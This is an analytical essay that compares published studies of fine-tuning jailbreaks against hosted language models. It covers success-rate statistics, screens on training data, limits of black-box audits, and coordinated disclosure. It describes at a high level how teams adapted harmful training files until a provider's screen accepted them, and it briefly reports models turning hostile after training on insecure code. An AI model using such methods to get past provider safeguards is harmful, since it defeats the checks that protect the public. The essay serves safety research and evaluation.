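Li and colleagues write that their result "clearly exceeds" the 57% that Kazdan and colleagues reported for GPT-4o, "at a fraction of the data and cost". Their headline figure is 97%, but the comparable result, for GPT-4o on HEx-PHI, is 96.2%, which is still 39 points higher than Kazdan and colleagues' figure.

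The two teams used the same list of requests but counted successes differently. Kazdan and colleagues seem to have taken one answer per request. Li and colleagues took five and counted a request as a success if any was harmful, so their figure is a best-of-5 rate.

If Kazdan and colleagues had also taken five answers per request, their rate would have depended on how much the chance of success varied between requests. If every answer had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have been 1 − 0.43⁵, or 98.5%. If the model always complied with 57% of the requests and never with the rest, the rate would have stayed at 57%. In an intermediate case, where the chance of success for each request follows a Beta distribution with *a* = 0.57 and *b* = 0.43, the rate would have been 81%.

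Conversely, a best-of-5 rate of 96.2% is compatible with any one-shot rate from 48% to 96%. The one-shot rate would be 48% if all requests were equally difficult, since 1 − 0.52⁵ is 96.2%. Li and colleagues' one-shot rate could therefore be lower than 57%, and the counting rule alone could account for the whole gap.

The judges also differed, which probably lowered the success rate Li and colleagues reported. They accepted only answers with the top harmfulness score, while Kazdan and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the model had tried to answer in a way that would promote the user's harmful intention. The first rule should reject some answers that the second accepts. But the chance of at least one false positive rises when five answers are judged. If a judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each failed answer, it will flag at least one of five failures 23% of the time.

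Neither paper gives a test date. Kazdan and colleagues first told OpenAI about their attack on 17 January 2025, so they had tried it by then. Li and colleagues tested later, and OpenAI could have changed the model or its checks in the meantime.

Another difference is that Kazdan and colleagues limited themselves to harmless data, while Li and colleagues tried to get harmful examples past the data screen. OpenAI blocked their early attempts, and they adapted the data until the company accepted it. They don't report how many jobs OpenAI rejected. Their 96.2% is a rate per accepted job, and nobody can calculate the rate per submitted job for either attack.

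The claim about cost is better supported. Li and colleagues spent about $6 on a training job and Kazdan and colleagues about $85, though the $6 excludes rejected attempts. Kazdan and colleagues limited their data to save money. In their open-weight experiments, the attack succeeded more often with more data, so more data may also raise its 57% success rate on GPT-4o.

In both papers, the attack got harmful answers to most HEx-PHI requests from a version of GPT-4o. In the earlier study, that version had complied with only 8.6% of the requests before fine-tuning. With five tries, Li and colleagues' attack worked on nearly every request, but the figures don't show which attack would succeed more often on a single try.

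Li and colleagues could remove the biggest obstacle to comparison by publishing the share of all answers that succeeded. This would not require another training job, because they already have five scored answers for each request.

### What the plus-or-minus values measure

Kazdan and colleagues report their main result as a success rate of 57% ± 2.9 points. The standard error for 300 requests at that rate is also 2.9 points, so the reported ± 2.9 is almost certainly a standard error. In that case, the 95% confidence interval is 51% to 63%.

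Most of the other values in their two tables of hosted results are too small to be standard errors.

| Model and training | Rate | Reported ± | One standard error for 300 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, their own attack | 57% | 2.9 points | 2.9 points |
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning | 8.6% | 1.6 points | 1.6 points |
| GPT-4o, an older attack | 6% | 0.33 points | 1.4 points |
| GPT-4o, ordinary fine-tuning | 4.3% | 0.2 points | 1.2 points |
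| GPT-4o, another older attack | 1.3% | 0.04 points | 0.7 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku, their own attack | 72% | 1.2 points | 2.6 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku before fine-tuning | 1.3% | 0.1 points | 0.7 points |

A missing square root may explain most of the mismatches. Taking the square root of *n* but not of *p*(1 − *p*) changes the usual formula, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), to *p*(1 − *p*)/√*n*. For 72% and 300 requests, this gives 1.2 points, the value in the table. It also gives the 0.33, 0.2 and 0.1 after rounding, but not the 0.04. The paper doesn't explain the calculation, so this is only a guess.

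The error has little effect on the main findings. The 95% interval for Claude 3 Haiku widens from 70–74% to 67–77%, still far above the baseline. The error does affect a smaller claim. Ordinary fine-tuning and the two older attacks left GPT-4o below its baseline of 8.6%, and Kazdan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI might moderate fine-tuned models more strictly. With the correct standard errors, and treating the tests as independent, 6% is only 1.2 standard errors below the baseline, so chance could easily explain it. The 4.3% result is borderline, and only 1.3% is clearly lower.

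*No, of Course I Can!*, the 2026 conference version of the paper, repeats the 57% and 72% in its abstract without error margins. Neither margin in the original includes variation between training jobs. If jobs varied as much as in the earlier invented study, the 95% interval around 57% would run from about 37% to 77%.

Li and colleagues use ± for a different quantity, the standard deviation between five separately trained models. Their ±0.5 points includes some variation from training but not chance variation from the choice of requests. If they used all 300 HEx-PHI requests, the choice of requests alone would give 96.2% a standard error of 1.1 points. The margins therefore don't show that 96.2 ± 0.5 is about six times as precise as 57 ± 2.9.

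Yoon and colleagues don't define the margins on their success rates. Since they averaged five answers per request, the margins may describe the spread between five rounds of answers from one model, which would leave out variation from training and from the choice of requests. Murphy and colleagues, the clearest of the six teams, report 95% intervals and account for the correlation between results for the same request.

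### Comparisons within one study

Comparisons are more reliable when one team tests both attacks with the same requests and the same judge. When Halawi and colleagues left out the harmful part of their training data, the success rate fell from 99.4% to 25.8% on the same 520 requests. Random variation in a single training job is unlikely to explain a gap of 74 points.

A shared test can also reveal a difference between two attacks whose success rates are both near 100%. Murphy and colleagues took the answers that Halawi and colleagues' models had given to AdvBench requests. They then trained GPT-4 with their own attack, using identical training settings, and gave it the same requests. Its answers were significantly more harmful. A score that includes the quality of the answers can still rise when the compliance rate is already 99.4%.

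Results from Yoon and colleagues show how misleading a comparison across studies can be. Their attack had a 59.1% success rate on GPT-4o, and Kazdan and colleagues had reported almost the same rate, 57%, for an older attack, with the same requests and the same instructions to the judge. But when Yoon and colleagues ran the older attack themselves, it did much worse than theirs.

Yoon and colleagues' comparison is fair only for an attacker with very little data, because they gave every attack ten training examples, while Kazdan and colleagues had used 1,000. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that the older attacks may need more examples or more training. For an attacker with very little data, the ranking is fairly robust, since their attack also came first on GPT-4o with four other sets of requests, each with its own judging instructions.

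Their judge is a weaker point. Two people labelled 288 answers, half of them harmful and half harmless. The judge agreed with one person on 82.3% of the answers and with the other on 81.2%, and the two agreed with each other on 76.0%. Since the two people disagreed on about a quarter of the answers, a two-point difference in success rates between papers means very little.

Success rates still vary between training jobs when the judge and requests are the same. Yoon and colleagues tested a more cautious version of their attack, and the success rate on GPT-4o fell from 59.1% to 52.7%. If each figure comes from one job, and jobs vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, two equally effective versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. A similar fall on GPT-4.1, from 70.2% to 65.3%, makes a real difference more likely.

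The same problem affects the comparison between providers in Kazdan and colleagues' paper. With the same requests and judge, the attack success rate was 72% for Claude 3 Haiku and 57% for GPT-4o. With a standard deviation of 10 points between jobs, two equally vulnerable models would differ by at least those 15 points nearly a third of the time. One job on each model isn't enough to show that Anthropic's model was easier to attack.

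#### The same attack on different platforms

Comparing providers also requires choosing what to hold constant. Murphy and colleagues report that OpenAI and AWS screened training data, while Google's Vertex AI service didn't. For their main comparison, they used a data mix that could pass the stricter screens, even on Google's models. When they removed this limit, Gemini 1.5 Flash's harmfulness score rose by around 50 percentage points and Gemini 2.0 Flash's by 10 to 20.

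The main comparison therefore shows how the models respond to roughly the same training, so it is better for comparing the models themselves. A customer or regulator who wants to know how much harm each service allows needs the other comparison, in which the attacker does whatever the service permits. In the main comparison, the training data was not quite the same for Claude 3 Haiku, because AWS flagged the harmless part and the researchers had to replace it.

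Murphy and colleagues calculate a 95% interval for each attack's rank, which shows the range of ranks it could plausibly hold. Their strongest type of attack ranked first against GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They could establish only that it was in the top two against Claude 3 Haiku and in the top three against Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Studies also need a consistent rule for counting rejected jobs. Kazdan and colleagues recorded a success rate of zero when OpenAI refused openly harmful training data, while Yoon and colleagues wrote "Blocked" and gave no rate when OpenAI refused one of the older attacks on all three GPT-4.1 models. Both tables report the refusals clearly, but averaging their results would mix rates per submitted job with rates per accepted job.

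### Headlines that say "up to"

An "up to" figure is the maximum of a set of results. Zhan and colleagues write "up to 95%" about a main test with only one result, 94.9%, so their figure is just that result rounded.

Li and colleagues report different success rates in different parts of their paper. They give "above 97%" for both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in the abstract, "up to 97%" in the introduction, and "over 96%" for OpenAI's GPT-4 series in the conclusion. They tested four OpenAI models on two lists of requests, AdvBench and HEx-PHI, and the eight results range from 95.7% to 99.5%. The abstract's figure is correct for AdvBench, where GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored 98.5% and 97.9%, but not for HEx-PHI, where they scored 96.2% and 95.7%. The introduction's figure is lower than the highest result, and the conclusion's is slightly too high for GPT-4.1 on HEx-PHI.

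These differences are small because every result is high. A larger difference appears in the same paper's open-weight experiments. The text gives success rates between 94.7% and 97.6% on HEx-PHI with one defence in place, but that range omits the table's 81.3% for Gemma, the only model on which the defence made a substantial difference.

When results vary more, reporting only the highest can give a different impression. Yoon and colleagues tested four models, and their abstract lists all four success rates: 54.8%, 59.1%, 70.2% and 81.7%. "Up to 82%" would have been true, but only GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest GPT-4.1 model they tested, reached that rate. The rate for GPT-4.1-mini was 27 points lower.

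The maximum success rate also tends to rise with the number of results. If an attack works 57% of the time on average, and its success rate varies between training jobs with a standard deviation of 10 points, a team that tests eight models on 300 requests each could typically report "up to 72%".

The maximum success rate is still useful to a provider, since an attacker can choose the weakest model the provider offers. It is much easier to interpret if the abstract also gives the lowest rate, the number of models and request sets tested, and the model that produced the maximum.

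## What a black-box test of one platform can and cannot show

Even a carefully measured and clearly reported success rate supports some conclusions better than others. All the hosted results compared above come from black-box tests, in which the researcher sees only what goes into the provider's system and what comes out. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, argues that such tests give concrete evidence about the specific system audited and show how it would behave in practice. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that auditors who can also examine a model's inner workings learn far more, and that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditors had.

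### Seven claims and the evidence they need

| Claim, from weakest to strongest | Least evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| A bypass existed on a given date | One harmful answer, checked by a person, to a request that the base model refuses |
| The attack worked at a given rate | A defined set of requests, a counting rule, a tested judge, and the numbers of jobs submitted and accepted |
| The result is repeatable | Several training jobs, and a later repeat on a system known to be the same |
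| One model is weaker than another | Several jobs on each model, with the same requests, judge and effort by the attacker |
| A particular safeguard failed | Observations that no other safeguard would have produced, or the provider's confirmation |
| Other platforms share the flaw | The same test on those platforms |
| Real-world risk has risen | Evidence that the answers help people do harm they couldn't have done as easily without them |

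The order of claims in the table is rough, since a researcher can show that two platforms share a flaw without knowing which safeguard failed on either. Most published attacks support the first claim well and the second under the conditions tested. The claims in the lower half are harder to establish from outside the platform, no matter how many requests the researcher sends.

### One success, and none in 300

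The first claim is only that something happened, so a single case is enough to prove it if the case passes two checks. A person should read the answer, because automated judges make mistakes, and the base model should have refused the same request several times. In one of the tests above, GPT-4o complied with 8.6% of requests before any fine-tuning, so one harmful answer from a fine-tuned model may not be a result of the training. About 30 refusals in a row would show, with 95% confidence, that the base model has less than a 10% chance of complying with that request.

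A failed attack proves much less. If a model complies with a share *p* of requests, the chance that it refuses *n* independent requests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with no successes, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If none of 300 requests succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 1%. A model that complied with 1% of requests would produce no successes in about one such test in twenty.

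| Result | Highest true rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| No jobs accepted out of 5 | 45% |
| No jobs accepted out of 10 | 26% |
| No successes in 60 requests | 4.9% |
| No successes in 300 requests | 1.0% |
| No successes in 3,000 requests | 0.1% |

A rate of 1% can still be a problem, because an attacker can repeat each request many times.

The limit also assumes that the judge is perfect and the results are independent. If the judge misses a quarter of real successes, the limit after 300 recorded failures is 1.3%. If the requests fall into ten categories and the model treats every request in a category alike, the researcher has only ten independent results, and the limit rises to 26%. The limit also applies only to the fine-tuned model that was tested. A second job on the same data could produce a model that complies more often, and a different attack might work on the first try.

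### Which safeguard let the attack through?

A researcher who gets a harmful answer from a hosted fine-tuned model knows that no data screen rejected the training file, no test of the finished model blocked its release, and no filter blocked the answer. The researcher doesn't know whether each check was switched on, whether the provider designed it to catch this kind of attack, or how close it came to catching it. A refusal is even harder to interpret because it could come from the model or from a filter.

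A bypass also doesn't show that a safeguard malfunctioned. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes an automated agent that audits fine-tuning jobs. In its best configuration, the agent caught 56.2% of adversarial jobs while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. A check like this could work exactly as intended and still miss more than four in ten attacks.

#### Does OpenAI moderate fine-tuned models more strictly?

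Some of Kazdan and colleagues' fine-tuning jobs left GPT-4o complying with fewer harmful requests than before, and they suggested that stricter moderation was the cause. Chance could account for some of the fall, but Fraser and colleagues saw a similar one in GPT-4o-mini. There are at least two other possible explanations. OpenAI might train the model on safety examples alongside the customer's data, or the customer's data might itself have made the model more cautious. Stricter moderation, added safety training and the customer's data could each reduce harmful answers, so we can't tell them apart from the success rate alone.

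A filter that acts on finished answers may leave traces, such as an error notice or a reply that stops midway. One failed answer in Kazdan and colleagues' paper breaks off where the requested content should begin and ends with the words "Content moderated". If OpenAI's system inserted those words, they are good evidence of a filter. To show that the filter is stricter with fine-tuned models, a researcher would also have to get the same text from the base model and see it pass the filter.

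Some services return log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each of the top candidates for the next token. Training that strengthens refusals should make the opening words of a refusal more likely, whereas a filter applied after the model generates its output does not change these probabilities.

A researcher could separate the effect of OpenAI's training method from that of the customer's data by training the hosted model on its own answers to harmless questions. Fraser and colleagues did this with a small Llama model, which became only slightly less safe. If a hosted model trained this way became clearly safer, the data could hardly be the reason. The test would need more than the 300 requests that Kazdan and colleagues used. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 4.3% from one of 8.6%, a researcher would need about 510 requests to each model, before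 allowing for variation between fine-tuning jobs.

#### Does each model screen its own training data?

Li and colleagues guess instead that the model a customer chooses to fine-tune also screens the training data. OpenAI blocked their early files but accepted the later ones, which they had prepared separately for each of four models.

Acceptance alone doesn't show which model did the screening. In the same paper's simulations, about 80% of the disguised examples passed a screen run by GPT-4.1, and 79% passed one run by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, although the researchers had prepared them with a third model. One common screen for all jobs might therefore have accepted the files too. A user's report in *Fine-tuning blocked* is also inconclusive. OpenAI accepted the user's file for GPT-3.5 but rejected it for every GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o model. This could happen if each model screened its own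 data, if OpenAI applied a common screen only to newer models, or if it tightened a common screen between the accepted and rejected jobs.

Researchers don't agree on how much flagged data OpenAI tolerates. Li and colleagues write that OpenAI rejects a job over a single flagged example. Kazdan and colleagues assumed a limit of 15% of the examples. The rejection notice quoted in the forum thread refers to "too many examples" that break the rules.

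A crossed experiment would test Li and colleagues' guess without harmful data. Models sometimes flag harmless text by mistake, and they don't all make the same mistakes. A researcher could look for four harmless files, each accepted by a different one of four models and flagged by the other three, and submit every file for every model. If each model screens its own data, OpenAI should accept the four jobs in which file and model match and reject the other twelve. If a common screen handles every job, the choice of model should make no difference. If four of the sixteen jobs succeeded at random, they would be exactly the matching four about once in 1,820 times. OpenAI could also settle the question by saying how its screen works.

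### Why a rejected job is ambiguous

A rejected job sometimes means that the provider's safeguards worked, but customers also report rejections that seem unrelated to any attack. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer removed every example that the public moderation model flagged, and OpenAI still refused the rest as unsafe. In a reply in *Fine-tuning blocked*, a user complains that OpenAI blocked a dataset a month after they invested in it. These reports are unverified, and the customers may have misjudged their own data.

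A fine-tuning job can fail without the safeguard having rejected it. According to *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* (2026), a reposted forum message, one customer's GPT-4.1 mini job finished training and then failed during the safety evaluation because of an internal error. A researcher who recorded that job as "blocked" would wrongly count a software fault as a success for the safeguard.

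False alarms may outnumber correct rejections. Suppose that one training job in 1,000 is an attack and the provider's check performs like the auditing agent described above. Among 100,000 jobs, the check would catch 56 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flag 999 harmless jobs, so about one rejection in 19 would be correct. Even when a file does contain an attack, the check may have rejected it because of something else in the file. AWS, for example, flagged the harmless part of Murphy and colleagues' training data.

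Researchers can remove part of the ambiguity by reporting the stage at which a job stopped, which customers can find in OpenAI's event log for that job. A rejection before training points to the data screen, and one after training points to the test of the finished model. Researchers can also resubmit the same file to check whether the decision is stable, and submit a harmless file at the same time to check whether the service is accepting anything.

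### Testing a developer's model on a reseller's platform

Some developers' models are also sold through cloud companies, which add their own safeguards. Kazdan and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku through AWS, so their result reflects the combination of Anthropic's model, the fine-tuning method and whatever AWS did to the data and the answers. It can't show how Claude 3 Haiku would have fared behind a different company's checks. The paper's comparison with GPT-4o is therefore between platforms as well as models.

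Azure is another example, because Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models there with its own data screen and safety test. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, reports that Azure rejected a GPT-4o training file for violence although, as the title indicates, OpenAI's public moderation model had passed it. OpenAI's private screen also rejects files that its public model passes, so this result doesn't show that Azure is stricter than OpenAI. To compare the two private screens, a researcher would have to send the same file to both companies on the same day.

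In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) explain that a safety finding applies to a configuration, which includes the weights, system prompts, filters and serving software. Two companies can offer different configurations under the same model name, so a finding about OpenAI's own service doesn't necessarily apply to Azure. Customers have no independent way to check that the two are equivalent. A paper can avoid confusion by naming both the company that developed the model and the one that ran the training job.

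### Can anyone repeat the test later?

#### Changes behind the same name

If a second team repeats a published attack and gets a lower success rate, the original result may have been wrong, the second team may have used a different method, or the provider may have changed the system. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that outsiders can't tell these explanations apart when a model's name doesn't identify a fixed configuration.

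A version date in a model's name only partly identifies what was tested. OpenAI's older API returns a "system fingerprint" with each answer, a code meant to identify the configuration that produced it. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 11,600 fingerprints for each of six OpenAI model names, always using the same prompt, seed and account. The four names that included a date each returned between 37 and 163 different fingerprints. Even for the most stable of these four, the most common fingerprint made up only 18.8% of the 11,600 collected.

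OpenAI hasn't documented exactly what the code covers, and a new code may reflect different hardware or serving software. The study therefore shows that dated model names don't identify one fixed configuration, but not that refusals changed. OpenAI has also deprecated the field containing the code and left it out of its newer API, so researchers are losing this limited evidence of configuration changes.

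In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a one-letter prompt to 189 hosted endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the log probabilities for the first token of the answer. They found 37 likely changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them on open-weight models. Azure had two changes on four endpoints. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning and would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Like the fingerprints, it can't show whether a change came from the model or the hardware, or whether it affected safety.

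Many services don't return log probabilities, but *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to detect model changes from the text of the answers alone. The method first searches for prompts on which even a tiny change to the model greatly alters the answers, then sends those prompts repeatedly. It costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method.

A provider can also change its data screen or its safety test of finished models without notice, and neither technique monitors these checks. A researcher could monitor them by resubmitting the same harmless file at intervals and recording each decision.

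#### Suspended accounts

A provider can also end a study by closing the account. OpenAI's *Safety checks* warns that an entire organization can lose access after repeated violations, and that enforcement criteria may change with real-world usage or new model releases. A university team that shares an account with other departments may therefore put those departments' work at risk too.

Warnings also distort the results. OpenAI's monitoring had almost certainly flagged the ten requests that Fraser and colleagues dropped after its warning, so the remaining 430 are a weaker test of that monitoring. A team that stops after a suspension should report how many requests it had sent by then, because an attacker might face the same limit.

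#### OpenAI's closing of self-serve fine-tuning

It will soon be impossible to repeat any of these tests on OpenAI's platform. OpenAI told customers on 7 May 2026 that it was winding down self-serve fine-tuning, and its retirement schedule lists these dates.

| Date | What ends |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | New training jobs for organizations that had never fine-tuned a model |
| 2 July 2026 | New training jobs for organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
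| 23 October 2026 | Access to fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano |
| 6 January 2027 | New training jobs for the remaining active customers |
| 14 January 2027 | Access to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, including fine-tuned versions |

OpenAI announced the October date in April 2026. It announced the last date only on 14 October 2026, three months ahead. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less, and the schedule includes no reason for the shorter notice.

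Independent replication ended well before the models' shutdown. Since May 2026, teams that had never used the platform have been unable to train models on it. In July, teams that had left their fine-tuned models idle for two months lost the ability to create fine-tuning jobs, even if they had published an attack. Anyone still eligible can train until 6 January 2027 and then has eight days to test the result. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. That could keep an old model available for a replication, but it wouldn't restore the data screen used in 2025.

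Nobody will then be able to check a disputed rate for these models by running the attack again on OpenAI's platform. The published rates will still be evidence that a bypass existed, and other researchers can reanalyse the models' answers if the original team kept them.

#### Fine-tuning from other providers

OpenAI's schedule applies to its own platform. Microsoft's documentation describes fine-tuning on Azure, Google Cloud's covers Gemini models, and AWS announced fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku in 2024. These documents don't guarantee that a particular model can still be fine-tuned in late 2026, because a company can stop accepting training jobs for a model while still selling access to it. Researchers should record the provider's list of supported models on the day they start work. Developers can still fine-tune open-weight models on their own machines, but this doesn't test any provider's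 safeguards.

### From one platform to others

A result on one platform can suggest that others have the same flaw, but how strongly depends on the flaw. Results from many open-weight models and from three developers' hosted models support the general finding that fine-tuning weakens refusals. A particular file, however, may get past only one company's data screen, since each company writes its own rules.

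Even effects inside the model don't always carry over to other models. In 2025, researchers reported that GPT-4o became hostile and deceptive on unrelated questions after training on insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment with a larger test of 240 prompts. The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open-weight models showed it consistently across random seeds, and it was concentrated in the largest models. Researchers have reproduced lost refusals, a different kind of harm, much more widely. Still, these results show that success on one prominent model is a poor basis for a claim about models in general.

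Testing a second platform helps most when the attack works there too, because one success proves that the flaw isn't unique to the first platform. A failure is as ambiguous as a rejected job, because the second provider may have a better screen, the model may be more robust, or the attack may need adjusting.

### From compliance to real-world risk

A compliance rate alone doesn't show that an attack has made the world more dangerous. That claim also needs evidence that the answers are useful and that an attacker couldn't get the same help elsewhere. Attackers can already remove refusals from open-weight models without passing any provider's checks. A fine-tuned hosted model adds to the risk mainly where it is more capable than those models, or cheaper and easier to use.

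Experts could measure that difference by comparing how far people get on a task with the fine-tuned hosted model and with the best freely available alternative. The comparison should include the cost of rejected jobs and the chance that the provider closes the account partway through. Documented cases of misuse would be more direct evidence, but providers are better placed than outside researchers to find them.

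Risk also depends on who has access, even if the success rate stays the same. In April 2026, anyone who could sign up for OpenAI's fine-tuning service could use an attack that worked on GPT-4.1. From 7 May, only organizations that had already used the service could do so, and in January 2027 the remaining users lose access too.

### Controls that strengthen a test

| Control | Explanation it helps to rule out | What it leaves open |
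|---|---|---|
| The base model, with the same requests on the same day | The model already complied before training | Whether any training would have had the same effect |
| A harmless fine-tune of similar size | Ordinary training weakened the refusals | Variation between jobs |
| Repeated jobs | One unusual model produced the result | Later changes by the provider |
| Dated logs of model versions, notices and job events | A recorded change during the test caused the result | Changes that the provider doesn't announce |
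| A second platform | Only one provider has the problem | Why the two results differ |
| Confirmation from the provider | The researchers misunderstood what they saw | Anything the provider didn't confirm |

Kazdan and colleagues' results show why a test should include a harmless fine-tune as a control. On GPT-4o, their attack raised compliance far above the level after ordinary fine-tuning. On the open-weight model Gemma-2-9B without defences, compliance reached 35% after the attack and 34% after ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data. Without the control, the whole rise on Gemma would have seemed to come from the attack. When the researchers added defences, the attack retained more of its effect than ordinary fine-tuning did, which is the advantage they claim for it.

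A provider's confirmation supports only the claims it covers. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed statements that they understood the vulnerability Kazdan and colleagues had reported. These endorsements are strong evidence that the bypass existed. For Claude 3 Haiku, the confirmation came from Anthropic, the model's developer, although the test ran on AWS. Neither statement covers the measured success rates, and OpenAI's doesn't address the guess about stricter moderation.

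The order of the jobs is also a useful control, at no extra cost. A team with a budget for ten jobs could alternate five on attack data with five on harmless data, so that a change in the platform partway through affects both groups about equally. It could also test the base model before the first job and after the last. If the two results differ by more than chance would explain, the platform changed during the study, and the team should compare only jobs that ran close together.

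## How researchers report and disclose their findings

Black-box tests suggest some things that only the provider can confirm, so researchers have a practical reason to contact the provider before they publish. An early warning also gives the provider time to protect its customers. Software researchers call this practice coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the maker first, and the two agree on when and how to publish.

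### Where the software routine fits badly

A researcher who finds a software bug usually sends the software's maker the steps to reproduce it privately. The maker confirms the bug and writes a patch, and the researcher publishes the details once users have had time to install it. The details usually stay confidential for 90 days, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024). If a bug affects several makers, a coordinator such as the CERT centre at Carnegie Mellon University can contact them all. Some makers pay the finder a reward, called a bug bounty.

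This schedule assumes that the maker can write a patch. A provider can block one training file and others like it, or filter the finished model's answers, but neither step repairs the underlying weakness. Researchers have proposed many ways to make safeguards survive fine-tuning, but Murphy and colleagues point out that none has proved robust. After 90 days, the provider may only have made the attack harder. One advantage of hosted services over ordinary software is that a provider can apply a change for every customer at once, without waiting for anyone to install it.

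One attack may also work on several companies' models. Murphy and colleagues' attack worked on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so warning only one company before publishing would have left the other two unprepared. But warning all of them can conflict with a company's rules. Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal a vulnerability to any third party without notice, according to the policy quoted in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Read literally, "third party" includes Google and OpenAI, so a researcher should tell Anthropic that they plan to warn the others.

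Finally, a reader may be able to use a jailbreak from its description alone. Kazdan and colleagues followed the directions in Halawi and colleagues' paper to recreate its training data, so that they could compare that attack with their own. The rebuilt attack was ineffective on small open-weight models with 5,000 training examples, but Halawi and colleagues had used it only on hosted models and very large open ones. Because the description was enough to recreate the data, withholding code or data may delay attackers less than it would for a complicated software exploit.

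### What four teams did

The researchers who ran the hosted tests vary in how fully they report what they told providers. In the table, "not stated" means that the team's disclosure statement or post doesn't give the information.

| Work | Whom the team told | Notice before publication | What it held back | What it released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | OpenAI | Some, length not stated | Its own harmful requests, the answers, and the data needed for the jailbreak | The results, including some on a public list of requests, with code promised for later |
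| Halawi and colleagues, 2024 | OpenAI | More than 90 days | Not stated | The method and results |
| Murphy and colleagues, February 2025 post | Not stated | Not stated | Parts of a harmful answer | The method and early results |
| Murphy and colleagues, July 2025 paper | Some affected companies | Some, length not stated | Not stated | The method, results, datasets and scripts |
| Kazdan and colleagues, 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI first told on 17 January 2025, Anthropic's date not stated | Not stated | The method, results and sample data |

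#### Qi and colleagues

Qi and colleagues withheld the most. They edited some existing harmful requests to make them more realistic, and the jailbroken models replied with what might have been real links to malicious websites. They decided not to publish those requests or the answers. To let others check the work, they reported results on a public list of less practical requests. They promised to release their training and evaluation code, but not all the data needed for the jailbreak. They argued that the code would hardly help attackers because ordinary fine-tuning already weakens refusals.

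They also accepted that OpenAI might use their report to improve its checks before anyone could repeat the experiment. They thought safer models were worth the loss of reproducibility.

The team withheld the requests only "at this stage", and its public test set, HEx-PHI, later became the basis for most of the hosted tests compared above. If every version had stayed private, later teams would have needed another common list, and their success rates would have been even harder to compare.

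#### Halawi and colleagues

Halawi and colleagues worked through OpenAI's external testing programme and gave the company more than 90 days' notice. When they published in June 2024, only trusted commercial partners could fine-tune GPT-4, so most readers couldn't have tried the attack. But access widened, and by January 2025 Kazdan and colleagues were attacking GPT-4o through OpenAI's ordinary commercial service. A team that publishes because few people have access should ask the provider whether it plans to widen that access soon.

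#### Kazdan and colleagues

Kazdan and colleagues give the most detailed timeline. They first told OpenAI about the flaw on 17 January 2025 and submitted a formal report six days later. OpenAI acknowledged the vulnerability and awarded a bounty on 21 February, 35 days after the first contact. According to the abstract of the 2026 conference version, the bounty was $2,000, and Anthropic also acknowledged the attack as a vulnerability. The team spent about $85 on one training job, so the bounty would have paid for 23 more, enough to measure how much the 57% success rate varied between jobs.

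Both companies gave permission to publish. Two of the researchers and a colleague also described the attack on the website of ServiceNow, the software company where one of them worked. In that post, *Using harmless data to bypass AI alignment*, Dvijotham, Kazdan and Puri thank OpenAI's security team for its help with coordinated disclosure.

The paper gives less detail about disclosure for Claude 3 Haiku. It gives no dates for the contact with Anthropic and mentions no bounty from the company. The disclosure statement also leaves out AWS, although the attack ran on its platform. If AWS, which screened the training data, never received a report, it may have learned of the flaw only from the paper.

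#### Murphy and colleagues

On 3 February 2025, while OpenAI was still assessing the report from Kazdan and colleagues, another team published a different attack on the same service. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) gave early results for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and for an open-weight model from DeepSeek. Most of the team worked at FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley. They removed potentially dangerous details from a sample answer but described the training data closely enough for a reader to build something similar.

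The post does not mention any warning to the providers, though the team may have given one. The full paper, published five months later, reports that the team had shared its findings with some affected companies before publication. The post also advises defenders that a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped the attacks the team used. The later paper came with a public toolkit of datasets, training procedures and scripts, which makes its experiments easier for both researchers and attackers to repeat.

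### One report for several companies

A researcher who wants to warn every affected company has to find the right form for each one. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting problems with AI, run by developers, security agencies and public databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports. Eight coordinated with other organisations after receiving a report, and nine had some route to public disclosure. The forms had 7 to 53 fields. Many of the AI researchers consulted had never heard of the reporting channels at OpenAI and Anthropic.

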